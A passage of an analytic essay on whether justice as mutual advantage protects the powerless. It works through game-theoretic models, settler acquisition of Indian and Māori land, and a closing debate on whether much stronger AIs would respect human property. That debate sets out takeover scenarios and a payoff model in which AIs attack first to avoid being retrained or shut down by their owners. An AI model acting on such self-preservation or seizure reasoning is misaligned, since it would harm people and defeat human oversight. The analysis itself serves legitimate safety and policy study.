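Vanderschraaf, who helped to develop the idea of correlated conventions, tries to show that justice as mutual advantage can include the powerless. He calls the criticism that it excludes them the Vulnerability Objection. *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (Vanderschraaf, 2011) argues that this objection depends on an assumption the theory doesn't need, the Contribution Requirement, under which only people who contribute to the benefits of cooperation are entitled to a share.

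His model, which he also uses in his later book *Strategic Justice*, is a game that the members of a community play repeatedly. Eriksson (2022) describes the game in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*. In each round, members are paired and given roles at random. The provider produces a good and offers a share to the recipient, who may be active or inactive. An active recipient can reject the offer, which destroys the good and leaves both with nothing. An inactive recipient can do nothing, so the provider could safely keep everything. Ordinary members are sometimes inactive, as people are when they are ill, and a few members are inactive all their lives.

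Suppose the whole good is worth 10 to someone who keeps it and half is worth 7, because the first half meets more urgent needs. An ordinary member is the provider in half of the rounds, an active recipient in a quarter and inactive in a quarter. If providers always share equally, he averages 7. If they share only with active recipients, he keeps the whole good when he is the provider and the recipient is inactive, but he gets nothing when he is inactive himself, so he averages 6. Ordinary members are therefore better off if they all share with people who can't retaliate.

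Each provider would still gain 3 by keeping everything when he meets an inactive recipient. The rule prevents this by dividing members into innocent and guilty. A member becomes guilty by offering an innocent person less than half. From then on, providers offer him nothing, and active recipients reject every offer he makes. In the example, he gets something only when he is the provider and meets an inactive recipient, which happens in one round out of four. His average falls from 7 to 2.5, so he loses far more than the 3 he gained unless the game is about to end. Members who are inactive all their lives never offer anyone too little, so they always count as innocent. Anyone who refuses to share with them becomes guilty, and the other providers and active recipients punish him on their behalf.

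Vanderschraaf also considers a member who, by bad luck, meets only inactive recipients when he is the provider. He still gains from general sharing if he is inactive more than about 29 per cent of the time. The figure is nearly the same in the example for someone who is always either a provider or inactive. He gives up 3 when he provides and gains 7 when he is inactive, so he gains overall if he is inactive more than 30 per cent of the time.

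Eriksson accepts that the model works but objects that it answers the wrong question. Ordinary members gain by sharing with people who are temporarily inactive, because they will be in that position themselves, but they gain nothing by sharing with someone who is inactive for life. They would do better under a rule that excluded only him, and they could enforce it with the same punishments. If nobody could tell who was permanently inactive, they would have to share with all inactive members or with none, but Eriksson thinks it is usually easy to tell. Eriksson (2024) reviewed the replies to the Vulnerability Objection again and concluded that none of them solves the problem.

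*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* helps to show what Vanderschraaf has achieved. One objection is that a theory of mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable. Vanderschraaf's model answers it, because a single example of such protection is enough to show that it's possible. The model doesn't answer the further objection that the theory fails to guarantee this protection.

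Sugden makes a related point with a simpler game. Before Britain had a welfare state, workers in some places held a collection for any colleague who was too ill to work. In Sugden's model, one randomly chosen worker is ill each period, and the others contribute if he is in good standing. A worker loses his good standing if he fails to contribute when he should, and regains it the next time he contributes. Sugden then adds some workers who can never contribute, and supposes the others treat them as always in good standing.

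Suppose that there are 20 workers, two of whom can never contribute, and that each contribution costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the person who is ill. The average gain per period is:

| Collections for | An able worker gains | A worker who can never contribute gains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Able workers only | 1.7 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1.6 | 2.7 |

The rule of helping everyone can sustain itself. An able worker who refuses to help one of the two saves 1, but he then has one chance in twenty of falling ill in the next period and missing contributions worth 51. Every worker is also better off than with no collections. But each able worker loses 0.1 by including the two, who can't return the favour, so Sugden denies that the relation with them is mutually advantageous. He imagines mutual aid growing out of understandings between pairs, like Hume's two farmers who help each other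 with the harvest, and nobody would reach such an understanding with a person who could never help in return.

Sugden thinks other motives could still lead the workers to include disabled colleagues. Hume observes in the *Treatise* that a general rule "reaches beyond those instances, from which it arose". People who are used to saying that everyone who isn't ill should contribute can easily come to say that everyone who is able to should contribute. They may also think it inhumane to deny a colleague vital insurance because of a disability that is not his fault. Once they have adopted the wider rule, they keep to it because it is in their interest, and they come to regard helping as an obligation, just as they do following a rule of possession. Sugden doesn't see why it should matter whether this is an obligation of justice or of humanity.

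If the rule already gives the powerless the same protection as everyone else, he seems right that the name makes little difference. Vanderschraaf shows how self-interested people could keep to such a rule, and Sugden gives a plausible account of how they might come to adopt it. A rule against robbing powerless owners could work the same way, with strong players refusing to respect the possessions of anyone who broke it. But the strong would do better under the equally stable rule that protects only them.

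Sugden's game also requires the proportion of people who can't contribute to be small, and with strong newcomers it may be much larger. In the example, if fewer than eight of the 20 can contribute, the able workers are worse off with collections for everyone than with no collections. A few strong newcomers among many powerless owners would be in a position more like that, since they would have to give up nearly everything they could take to protect people who could do nothing for them. Habit could make them do so only if they already followed a rule of property among themselves and were used to treating it as a rule for everyone, which a single newcomer with no equals would not be.

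## What happened when stronger newcomers met established owners?

European colonists in North America had rules of property among themselves, and they paid for much of the land they settled. Yet between the early seventeenth century and the end of the nineteenth, nearly all the land in what is now the United States passed out of Indian hands. Hume blamed a temptation that comes with superior strength, but the cost of a war, the value of trade and the availability of allies to the Indians changed as well as the balance of strength.

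### Buying land or fighting for it

In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain when settlers bought land and when they seized it. In their model, two groups claim the same territory, and if neither drops its claim, they can bargain or fight. Because war destroys lives and goods, both sides can do better by settling if they agree on who would win. The terms of the settlement depend on what each side expects from a war.

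Suppose the land is worth 40 to each side, and a war would cost each side 10 whoever won. If they are equally strong, war is worth 10 to each on average, so the owners will sell for anything above 10 and the settlers will pay up to 30. If the settlers' chance of winning rises to 0.9, war is worth 26 to them, and they will pay at most 14. The owners would lose 6 on average by fighting, so they would rather leave with nothing. The two sides can avoid war in both cases, but the owners get much less in the second. A long peace is therefore poor evidence that newcomers respect property. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, tested a similar theory on American treaties and concluded that the government used its military superiority to lower the prices it paid.

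Wars happen in this model when the two sides disagree about who would win. If the owners think they would win seven times in ten, they will ask for at least 18, and settlers who expect to win nine times in ten won't offer that much. Kades (2000) adds in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* that one or two defeats were usually enough to persuade the Indians of a region that war wasn't worth fighting. War is also more likely if leaders can't make their followers keep a bargain, which Anderson and McChesney thought was a particular problem among the nomadic nations of the West.

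They also consider the standing army important. Settlers who wanted to take land by force once had to fight for it themselves or rely on local militias. A standing army fought for them at taxpayers' expense. If settlers bear only 2 of the 10 that a war costs, war is worth 34 to them and they will pay at most 6 for the land. Owners who believe they have an even chance of winning still want at least 10. When settlers bore the full cost, the two sides could have agreed on a price between 10 and 14, but now no price suits both, so they fight. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes Anderson and McChesney's point that a standing army also creates professional soldiers, who gain from war even when the population as a whole loses.

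Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio* reproduces the journalist John Tierney's summary of their counts. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Indians than it fought battles against them. Over the next three decades there were more battles than treaties, and after the army grew during the Civil War, the number of battles rose sharply and treaties ceased. According to Birzer's *Terry Anderson's SOVEREIGN NATIONS OR RESERVATIONS (1995)* (2017), Anderson later estimated that the Mexican War of 1846–48 added almost 11 battles a year and the Civil War about 25.

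These figures fit the theory about the army, but also other explanations. The Mexican War gave the United States a claim to California and the Southwest, so the army grew just as settlers were reaching many more Indian nations. Gold rushes and railways soon made the land more valuable. The end of treaties is also weaker evidence than it seems. Congress ended treaty-making in 1871 partly because the House of Representatives resented having to pay for agreements that only the Senate approved, and the government went on acquiring Indian land by statute and presidential order.

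### Why early colonists usually paid

Fighting was rarer than popular history suggests. Kades reports that the New England colonists fought only two wars against Indians in their first century, when they acquired most of the region's Indian land. One of them, King Philip's War in the 1670s, damaged or destroyed more than half the towns of Plymouth Colony and killed one in twelve of its men. In the 1790s, the United States suffered two crushing defeats in what is now the Midwest before it won a modest victory at Fallen Timbers. George Washington had advised Congress in 1783 that an Indian war could gain only land, and that buying the land was cheaper.

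Trade protected some owners better than others. The French mainly wanted furs, and Indians were much better trappers, so the French had a reason to keep them on their land. British colonists wanted farmland, and clearing the forests for it ruined the hunting. In the trade condition, *g* was high for the French and low for the British, and Kades suggests that this may explain why the French had more peaceful relations with the Indians.

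Indian nations could also seek help from rival empires. That became harder after France gave up its claims east of the Mississippi in 1763, although the young United States still worried that Indians might side with Britain or Spain.

These are all reasons of prudence, but the colonists also had a custom of treating Indians as owners. In *How the Indians lost their land*, the legal historian Banner (2005) argues that the English generally recognised Indian ownership and acquired land by contract. Since the colonists had reasons of both prudence and custom to buy land, the early purchases can't show how far custom alone would have restrained them.

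### From purchase to pressure

In the review *How the Indians Lost Their Land*, Foner calls Banner's book avowedly revisionist. Banner accepts that Indians lost almost everything, but he thinks earlier scholars exaggerated how much land whites simply seized, because most land changed hands through purchases and treaties. In this he agrees with Anderson and McChesney.

But Banner explains the decline differently. He sees no sharp line between voluntary and forced sales, and thinks transactions moved gradually from the first towards the second. Between 1790 and 1830, well before the army's expansion, American officials came to regard Indians as occupants of their land rather than its owners. Banner attributes this partly to pressure from squatters on Congress and partly to the growing distance between the frontier and policymakers. If he is right, many of the treaties that Anderson and McChesney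 count as trade were made when the owners were already losing their ability to refuse.

Kades makes the same objection more directly and calls the choice between raid and trade a false dichotomy. American negotiators bluffed, threatened and bribed. In the 1820s, when the leaders of the Creek nation refused to give up their land in Georgia, negotiators bribed a faction led by a chief, William McIntosh, to sign it away. The Creeks executed McIntosh for treason, but the United States had a signed treaty to use against them, and the leaders soon agreed to sell. Kades thinks the colonists chose whatever method was cheapest, and would have been more brutal or more humane if that had cost less.

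Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, build this into a model. The settlers choose how much violence or disruption to inflict, the owners choose how much to resist, the settlers offer a price, and the owners accept it or go to war. Settlers use violence to lower the price even when they expect to buy, and they use more of it when violence is easy for them and resistance is hard for the owners. War is less likely when the owners depend economically on the settlers, because they then value the settlers' goods more and an acceptable offer costs the settlers less. So although newcomers' dependence on trade protects owners, owners who depend on it themselves are in a weaker position.

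How much settlers wanted the land also mattered. In 1830 Congress provided money to move eastern Indians beyond the Mississippi. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, and prospectors had found gold on their territory. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force there, but the ruling did not protect them. A minority of Cherokee signed a removal treaty in 1835, which the nation rejected as invalid. The army later marched most of the others west, and thousands died. In Michigan, Indian communities also refused to leave, and only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales with money from earlier cessions. They were probably able to stay because V was lower in Michigan, where the soil and climate attracted fewer settlers.

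The models treat the newcomer as a single player, which is misleading here because an owner who bargained with the government could not rely on it to control its own citizens. In 1807 Congress authorised the army to remove squatters from Indian land, but the army rarely did so. In 1841 squatters won a permanent right to buy land they had occupied once it came up for sale. After gold drew miners to California, more than 100 Indian nations signed treaties that gave up most of their land and reserved about 8.5 million acres. The Senate rejected the treaties, and the nations lost the reserved land too, without compensation. One of California's senators said the whole army couldn't have kept miners off the reserved land.

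Indian sellers also could not always rely on the government to pay. The Independent Institute says the Santee Sioux of Minnesota sold 24 million acres in 1851 for $1.41 million, about six cents an acre. The government failed to pay what it owed, and after a crop failure in 1862 the hungry Santee went to war and lost. By Anderson and McChesney's count, the United States had paid some $800 million for Indian land by the twentieth century, but that total includes both fair sales and sales made under threat.

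Disease makes it hard to say how much of the loss was due to military strength. Epidemics could kill so many people that a nation no longer had the power to resist or needed all its land, even before any negotiator arrived. Settlers also depleted the game that Indians lived on, which made hunting grounds less valuable to the Indians. Both changes lower the price in the model, as a rise in *x* does. It is even harder to separate ideology from interest. Georgia's governor said in 1830 that "civilized peoples" had a right to the land because God had commanded mankind to subdue the earth. He may have believed this, but he was also expelling the Cherokee at the time.

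### A property rule among the strong

The European powers also needed to avoid fighting one another over America. They adopted what lawyers call the discovery rule, which gave the government whose subjects first discovered a territory title to it against all other European governments. That government could then complete its title by taking possession. Kades notes that governments often ignored the rule when it suited them, but it prevented at least some conflicts. The rule works like a Bourgeois convention with discovery as the signal, except that the people already living there don't count as the first to arrive.

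In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the US Supreme Court had to decide what title this left the Indians. Land companies had bought large tracts from the Illinois and Piankeshaw nations in 1773 and 1775. One investor, Thomas Johnson, left his share to his son, and William M'Intosh bought land in the same region from the federal government in 1818. *The Myth of Johnson v. M'Intosh* (Seifert 2004) describes the lawsuit as largely staged. A lawyer who belonged to the company persuaded M'Intosh to act as defendant and chose his lawyers, and the Johnson and M'Intosh claims did not overlap.

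The company lost anyway. Chief Justice John Marshall held that the Indians were "the rightful occupants of the soil", with a legal claim to keep it and use it as they wished. But they could not sell it to whomever they pleased, because discovery had given Britain ultimate title, which the United States had inherited. The government could grant the land to someone else while Indians still lived on it, although the new owner had to respect their right of occupancy.

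The ban on selling to other buyers lowered the price the Indians could get for their land. Several buyers who each valued a tract at 40 would bid the price up towards 40, but a single buyer would have to offer only slightly more than the owners expected to get by refusing. Kades considers this one of the main ways the colonists acquired land cheaply. The effect of the decision itself is hard to measure because Britain had already banned private purchases in 1763, and Congress had done the same from 1790.

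The discovery rule closely resembles the best rule for strong players, which is to respect one another's claims and exploit everyone else. But the Indians kept a right of occupancy that they could defend in American courts, and the legal scholar Felix Cohen credited Marshall with preserving it. They had no equivalent protection from the government, which could end their title by purchase or by what Marshall regarded as a just war. Marshall also described the tribes as formidable enemies whom it was prudent not to provoke, so they may have kept the right partly because they still had some strength.

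Seifert thinks Marshall followed Hume rather than Locke, because he treated property as something that custom creates and declined to decide whether farmers had a right "on abstract principles" to expel hunters. This is a plausible reading of the opinion, but it leaves open whose custom counts. The Indians had never accepted the discovery rule, and the judges who applied it belonged to the side that gained from it. But Justice Joseph Story, who had joined Marshall's opinion, said five years later that it violated natural law.

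### New Zealand

Before most settlers arrived in New Zealand, Britain promised to respect Māori property. More than 500 Māori chiefs eventually signed the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British first presented in February 1840. Its English text guarantees Māori "full exclusive and undisturbed possession" of their lands, forests and fisheries for as long as they wish, and makes the Crown the only permitted buyer. Nearly all the chiefs signed a Māori version, which promises them full chieftainship over their lands and gives the Crown something closer to a right to govern than to sovereignty.

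Britain was a great power, but the newcomers in New Zealand were weak. About 2,000 Europeans lived among perhaps 80,000 Māori, many of whom owned muskets and had used them in recent wars with one another. The settlers also depended on trade with Māori farmers, who grew much of Auckland's food in its early years and carried it there in their own ships. In London, missionaries and humanitarian officials wanted to protect Māori from uncontrolled settlement.

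For two decades, the Crown usually bought Māori land instead of taking it. It confiscated none after a war in the far north in 1845–46, which neither side clearly won. In *R v Symonds* (1847), New Zealand's Supreme Court drew on American cases such as *Johnson v. M'Intosh* but defended the owners' rights more firmly. It held that the Crown could end Māori title only with the owners' free consent, "at least in times of peace". The purchases were often poor bargains for the sellers. By 1864 the Crown had acquired roughly half of the country from Ngāi Tahu, the main tribe of the South Island, for less than £15,000, and it had not set aside the reserves the tribe expected.

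Most of the conditions that protected Māori property had weakened by then. Settlers outnumbered Māori by 1858. Grain prices had collapsed in 1856, when the Australian market shrank, and trade with Māori farmers became less important. Settlers wanted more land in the North Island at the same time as many Māori were deciding to stop selling, and in 1858 a group of tribes chose a king and placed their land under his protection. Britain had also given the settlers a parliament. Most Māori men could not vote for it because voters had to hold property individually, and Māori held land in common.

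War began in Taranaki in 1860, when the governor insisted on buying land that one man had offered and a senior chief refused to give up. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, the centre of the king's support. Britain eventually had more than 10,000 soldiers in the country, far more than Māori could keep in the field. British taxpayers paid much of the cost, and settlers hoped to get the land. Anderson and McChesney associate this situation with a standing army. The New Zealand Settlements Act of 1863 allowed the government to confiscate land in districts where it judged that tribes had rebelled. The government took more than three million acres, but later returned or paid for about half.

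The government said it was punishing rebellion, but the boundaries of the confiscated land suggest other motives. It took fertile land in the Waikato, including land owned by people who had not fought. Ngāti Maniapoto, a tribe to the south that had fought hard for the king, kept its territory. The king and his followers retreated there, and the region remained closed to settlers until the 1880s because the government did not want to pay for another campaign. Here the cost of fighting evidently protected owners better than their conduct or the treaty did.

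Māori lost far more land through law than through confiscation. From 1865 a new court converted tribes' common land into titles held by a few named individuals, who could sell to private buyers. Some owners sold willingly, but others had to sell to pay for surveys and court cases. Māori had competing buyers, which Indians lacked under *Johnson v. M'Intosh*, but competition was not enough to protect owners when one member of a group could start a process that dissolved the group's title.

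Strength, trade, demand for land and political control all changed within about 15 years, so we can't tell from this case which of them mattered most. Disease also reduced the Māori population, though immigration did more to shift the balance. Many officials saw a Māori king as a challenge to the Queen's authority and might have gone to war over that even with no land to gain.

The treaty came to matter again when Māori could not hope to enforce it by fighting. In 1877 the chief justice dismissed it as "a simple nullity" so far as it claimed to transfer sovereignty. But Māori kept petitioning and protesting, and in 1975 parliament created a tribunal to investigate breaches. Twenty years later the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes and agreed to a settlement of land and money worth NZ$170 million, a small fraction of the confiscated land's value. By then Māori were voters and citizens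 of the society that had taken their land, and could make their resentment felt without winning a war.

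## Would AI systems far stronger than people respect human property?

In New Zealand, the settlers usually bought land while they were weak and took much more of it once they were strong. AI systems could go through a similar change. Companies own the systems they build today and can delete them at will. But several are trying to build systems that outperform people at most work, and such systems might one day be able to overpower people. Some writers want AI systems to own property before then, so that the systems come to depend on the same rule that protects everyone else's property.

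### Why AIs might want to keep the rule

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that AIs that own property would have a reason to leave human property alone, even if they did not like people, share their values or need their work. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers. He would let AIs demand wages, make contracts and own whatever a person can own. In a February 2026 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he limited the proposal to future AIs that keep the same goals from one situation to the next.

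An AI with savings and trading partners has something to lose in a revolution. Even an AI that cared only about paperclips could work for wages and buy them. But Assadi's main point is that if a group of AIs killed people and took their property, the other AIs would see that owners can lose everything, and each would wonder whether it was next. They would work and invest less, so the robbers would find less to buy. In the terms used earlier for several strong players, Assadi claims that *q*R is greater than V, because the danger to the AIs' own property rule outweighs everything that people own. He thinks this would hold even if people did no useful work and lived off land and shares.

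Assadi's example is Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would win any war that followed. He thinks they hold back mainly because nobody's property would seem safe afterwards. He also cites Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned the peasants' crops. By his figures, industrial output fell by 80 per cent and the grain harvest by 40 per cent.

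Neither example is very close to the case of AIs and people. The Bolsheviks took from people who grew the food and ran the factories, in the middle of a civil war, so production would have fallen even if nobody else had feared losing their property next. AIs that took from people who no longer worked would not lose any workers. Alaskans are much like other Americans, so a rule that left them out could leave out anyone, but an AI might not worry in the same way about a rule that left out human beings.

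Assadi points out that hunter-gatherers have very little natural feeling for property. A good hunter who refuses to share his kill faces ridicule, then exile and sometimes murder. If people came to respect property because it helped them coordinate, AIs might do so for the same reason, even without any natural feeling for it. This is close to Hume's view that property is an artifice.

The economist Robin Hanson made a similar case in his 2009 blog post *Prefer Law to Values*. He compared people living among far more capable robots to someone choosing a country to retire to. A retired person has little to offer the locals and can manage without sharing their values, but needs them to obey laws that protect his savings. Hanson hoped that robots would use the same law with people as they used among themselves.

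### Three rules that could replace it

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if AIs would gain more from a different rule than they would lose by switching to it. He considers three alternatives.

In one scenario, a single AI owns everything. If one AI surpassed everybody else within days, it would not need anyone's work or trust, and no other AI would be left to draw conclusions from what it did. Whether this could happen depends on how much AI research speeds itself up. Assadi uses a model by Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, in which *r* is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. Each improvement brings the next one sooner if *r* is above 1, but progress peters out if it is below 1. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that *r* has recently been above 1. But developers' supplies of chips and data were also growing during those years, and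 they could not grow fast enough in a sudden takeoff, so he puts the chance of one at 5 to 10 per cent. He calls the underlying estimates extremely noisy.

If there is no takeoff, he expects AIs to overtake people in some skills long before others. The AIs would then work alongside people under human law for years, and would still be using that law when human work lost its value.

A second alternative limits property to those who are best at coordinating. AIs that could act together perfectly would not need property, since they could agree on who uses what. Assadi doubts that AIs will coordinate that well. Even fully rational parties can fail to agree, because each may hide what it can do and neither can bind its future self. Two AIs could build a third to enforce their agreement, but one of them might hide a back door in the enforcer.

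AI systems might still coordinate far better than people can. Assadi argues that this need not be fatal by comparing Amazon with a man who sells ice cream on the beach. The man could not understand Amazon's contracts and software, yet Amazon does not rob him. However, both are subject to a state that is stronger than Amazon. The comparison shows that a shared legal system can protect its least sophisticated members, but not that it would still do so if the most sophisticated members ran the courts.

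The third alternative is property for AIs only. Assadi asks why AIs would draw the line between themselves and people, when they could form coalitions that include some people and exclude some AIs. He thinks people would make that line stand out by denying rights to all AIs. He notes that slave revolts have led to indiscriminate massacres of free people, as in Haiti in 1804, when Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French. AIs that owned property and worked in firms with people would have less reason to see themselves as one side.

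### Can AIs rob people and still trust each other?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think a single AI may well end up in control, or that several may merge their goals into one successor. Even if AIs formed a society with its own property and laws, they see no reason for it to include people, because two AIs can agree to leave each other's things alone without agreeing that most of the Earth belongs to humans.

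They expect that an AI which took human property would keep its reputation among other AIs, just as people do not consider a farmer a thief for taking his hen's eggs. Human law gives animals few protections beyond those that suit human tastes, and for a long time many peoples did not respect the property of other cultures. AIs may also be able to inspect each other's minds, or redesign themselves so that others can see they are trustworthy. People could not take part in these arrangements because they could not tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

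Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws give most property to mice and let the mice make the big decisions by running across a board. They would not try to predict when this arrangement would end, but they are confident the human residents would soon hold nearly all the power.

Assadi says people do not trade with ants because ants cannot understand an offer. If they could, people might hire them to clean the insides of pipes, an example he takes from Katja Grace. AIs will be able to talk to people, so this obstacle will not arise. In the AXRP interview, Filan objected that a pig understands that it does not want to die, and people eat pigs even though AIs might one day treat people the same way. Assadi replied that animals don't respect each other's lives either, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will always know that stronger AIs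 are coming. The second reply is better, because fear of being next depends on what stronger AIs might do later, not on whether the present victim respects others' lives.

The dispute comes down to whether AIs could adopt a rule that excludes people without making their own property less secure. Suppose that one AI in ten would rob anybody, and that the other nine would never rob an AI. A trader sees an AI rob a person and wonders whether it is one of the dangerous ones. The answer depends on how the nine trustworthy AIs treat people:

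| Trustworthy AIs that would rob a person | Chance that an AI seen robbing a person would also rob an AI |
|---|---|
| All | 10% |
| Half | 18% |
| One in ten | 53% |

If every AI robs people, other AIs can't tell from a robbery whether the robber would rob them too, just as a farmer's neighbors can't judge how he would treat them from how he treats his hen. If hardly any trustworthy AI robs people, one that does looks dangerous and loses its trading partners, as Assadi expects. Each pattern sustains itself. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that a property rule that excludes people could be stable, and such a rule would give AIs no reason to fear for their own property. Assadi is also right that the first AI to break a rule that includes people could lose by it.

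So much depends on how hard it would be to move from one rule to the other. AIs that could talk to one another might announce in advance that they would take only human property. If enough trustworthy AIs joined in, taking part would no longer suggest that an AI was untrustworthy. AIs that could inspect each other's minds would not have to judge one another by their conduct.

People have also lived under rules that protected some owners and excluded others. European governments mostly accepted one another's claims in America under the discovery rule, while Indians lost nearly all their land. Assadi argues that Andrew Jackson's removal of the Cherokee was a mistake because it taught other Indian nations not to trust the United States and made later wars worse. But the rule already excluded those nations. To support his argument, Assadi would need to show that the removal made white Americans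 feel less secure in their own property, which he doesn't do.

His own proposal creates a similar difficulty. If AIs own themselves, the companies that built them lose some of their most valuable property. Assadi compares this with the end of slavery, after which people went on owning everything else. The comparison is apt, but it suggests that a society can abolish one class of property claims without alarming the remaining owners, as long as everyone can see which claims are affected. AIs might see an equally clear line between themselves and humans, and so abolish human claims without fearing for their own.

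Assadi can reply that there are few historical cases in which newcomers and owners began under the same law. He accepts that British settlers in Tasmania destroyed a people and took everything, but the gap in technology there was enormous and the two sides had never shared a system of property. AIs and people would have shared one for decades before the gap between them grew that wide.

### Which AIs would fear being next?

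In the interview, Assadi describes a future in which people do no useful work and there are three grades of AI, from A, the weakest, to C, the strongest. If B and C robbed the humans, A would see that it might be next. Filan suggests that A could feel quite safe, since the obvious place to draw the line is between those who do useful work and those who don't. Assadi answers that A will also become obsolete one day and, like the humans, will then have savings but nothing to offer. A, like anyone who expects to retire, should therefore not want a rule that lets others rob those who do no useful work.

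A rough calculation shows how strong this fear would have to be to deter the AIs. Suppose that people own a tenth of everything, and that the AIs seize that tenth and divide it in proportion to what each already has, with no losses from fighting or reduced production. Each AI becomes a ninth richer. On average it gains unless the robbery adds more than a 10 per cent chance that it will later lose everything. If people owned half of everything, the added chance would have to be more than 50 per cent. In this example, people are safer the less they own. Assadi expects AIs to end up with most property whatever people do, because they will earn more, and on this calculation that would help to protect what people had left.

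The calculation differs between AIs, because grade A may think its own turn is quite likely to come, while grade C has little to fear. Assadi suggested that C would hold back too because the weaker AIs might go on strike, or at least refuse to work for the same wages. Filan then imagined that the best AIs did 60 per cent of the work. They could kill the weaker AIs and run copies of themselves on the weaker AIs' computers, which makes conquest more tempting for AIs than it is for people. Assadi replied that the weaker AIs could destroy those computers first, and that an efficient economy may always need small, cheap models for simple work, so the victors would have to build replacements.

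A strike is also hard to organise. Each of the weaker AIs would rather keep its wages and let the others strike, so they will strike only if they expect enough others to join in. Locals who might unite against a strong newcomer face the same problem. The best AIs could make a strike less likely by offering the weaker ones a share of the human property.

The fear of being next also requires AI progress to continue for a very long time, so that every grade of AI expects a better one to follow. Assadi suggested that AIs might escape obsolescence through upgrades, but asked why people could not be upgraded too. Filan thought people would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design an AI to accept improvements and nobody designed the human brain that way.

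Filan also raised the worry that a few early thefts could undo the whole rule. He supposed that each AI had a 0.5 per cent chance of taking some human property. With 140 such AIs acting independently, it is more likely than not that at least one will. Assadi agreed that one theft makes the next more attractive and called this "somewhat concerning", though he thought other AIs might police the thieves to protect the system. He puts the risk of human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 per cent if people follow his advice, and perhaps twice that if they don't. Most of the remaining risk comes from a single AI, or a closely coordinated group, that quickly leaves the rest of the economy behind.

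### Trading with people instead of fighting them

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein also propose that AIs should be able to own property, make contracts and sue anyone who injures them. But in their model, AIs spare people because they gain more from trade than from war. The model treats all AIs as one player and all people as the other, so nobody in it fears being attacked next.

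They begin with present law, under which an AI is the property of its maker. If its goals differ even partly from the company's, the company has a reason to retrain it or shut it down, and the police and courts would take the company's side. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and people who expect it to strike have a reason to move before it does. An attack in the model aims to disable the other side for good. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the choice with these payoffs, the humans' first:

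| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 5,000 |
| **Humans attack** | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma, like Hobbes's account of life without a sovereign. The two sides can't escape it by signing a peace treaty, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a simple right not to be deleted would help. People would lose about as much from such a right as the AIs would gain, so the AIs would expect people to withdraw it.

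Small contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might design a vaccine in return for time on someone's computers. Without courts, each side does best to take what the other offers and give nothing back, so they make no deal and each gets a payoff of 1. If a court penalizes cheating, both keep their word and each gets 3. The AI also needs property rights, because without them its owner could take what it earned.

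Either side can still attack at any time and collect as much as 5,000, but an attack ends the trade for good. Trade brings in 3 a round, so after 1,667 rounds it has brought in more than an attack would. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides do better by trading, and that their promises to trade are therefore credible.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, and write that including it would generally just mean that more rounds were needed. But more rounds are not always enough. If each payoff is worth 99 per cent of the one before, even an endless series of 3s is worth only 300. The condition for trade given earlier, *g*/(1 − δ) ≥ V, requires a discount factor of at least 0.9994. If a round lasts a day, this means valuing next year's income at about 80 per cent of this year's, which a fairly patient AI would do, but almost nobody is patient enough if a round lasts a year. Their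 numbers are only illustrative, but their result does need a great deal of valuable trade fairly soon.

Salib and Goldstein point out that mutual attack remains an equilibrium even when trade is worth more than 5,000. The game is then a stag hunt, and expectations matter as they do for Hume's rowers. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, an AI does better to stay peaceful only if it thinks the chance that people will do the same is above one half. If trade is worth 10,000, the chance need only be above one sixth. Salib and Goldstein think the law could help with this too, because by giving AIs rights, people would show that they intended to cooperate.

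The model also requires people to have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein think they might, even if AIs were better at every job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour will pay an accountant $300 for a tax return that she could do herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time. Similarly, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay people to look after its servers and save its own computing time for something more valuable. People don't run on chips, so employing them would use little of the AI's computing power.

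If the AI is short of energy instead, people use up what it needs. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power stations and let people starve. People could still sell land and materials, but only until the AI had bought what it wanted.

Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence less likely. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other in the past have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies had something to offer one another, so the evidence doesn't show how one group would have behaved if it had no use for the other.

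The model is not meant for AIs that need nothing from people and could defeat them with almost no losses. Salib and Goldstein say rights would make no difference with such AIs. They think an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful to be in this position, because it would have to win before people could destroy the things it wanted. Rights might help an AI gain that much power by letting it earn money and spend it on becoming stronger. They would therefore attach duties to the rights and would not give AIs a right to copy or improve themselves.

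Salib and Goldstein's proposal protects people when there is a single AI, provided that human work stays valuable. Assadi's protects them when human work is worthless, provided that there are many AIs with limited ability to coordinate. Neither gives much protection to people who have nothing to sell and face AIs that act as one.

### Who would be the possessor?

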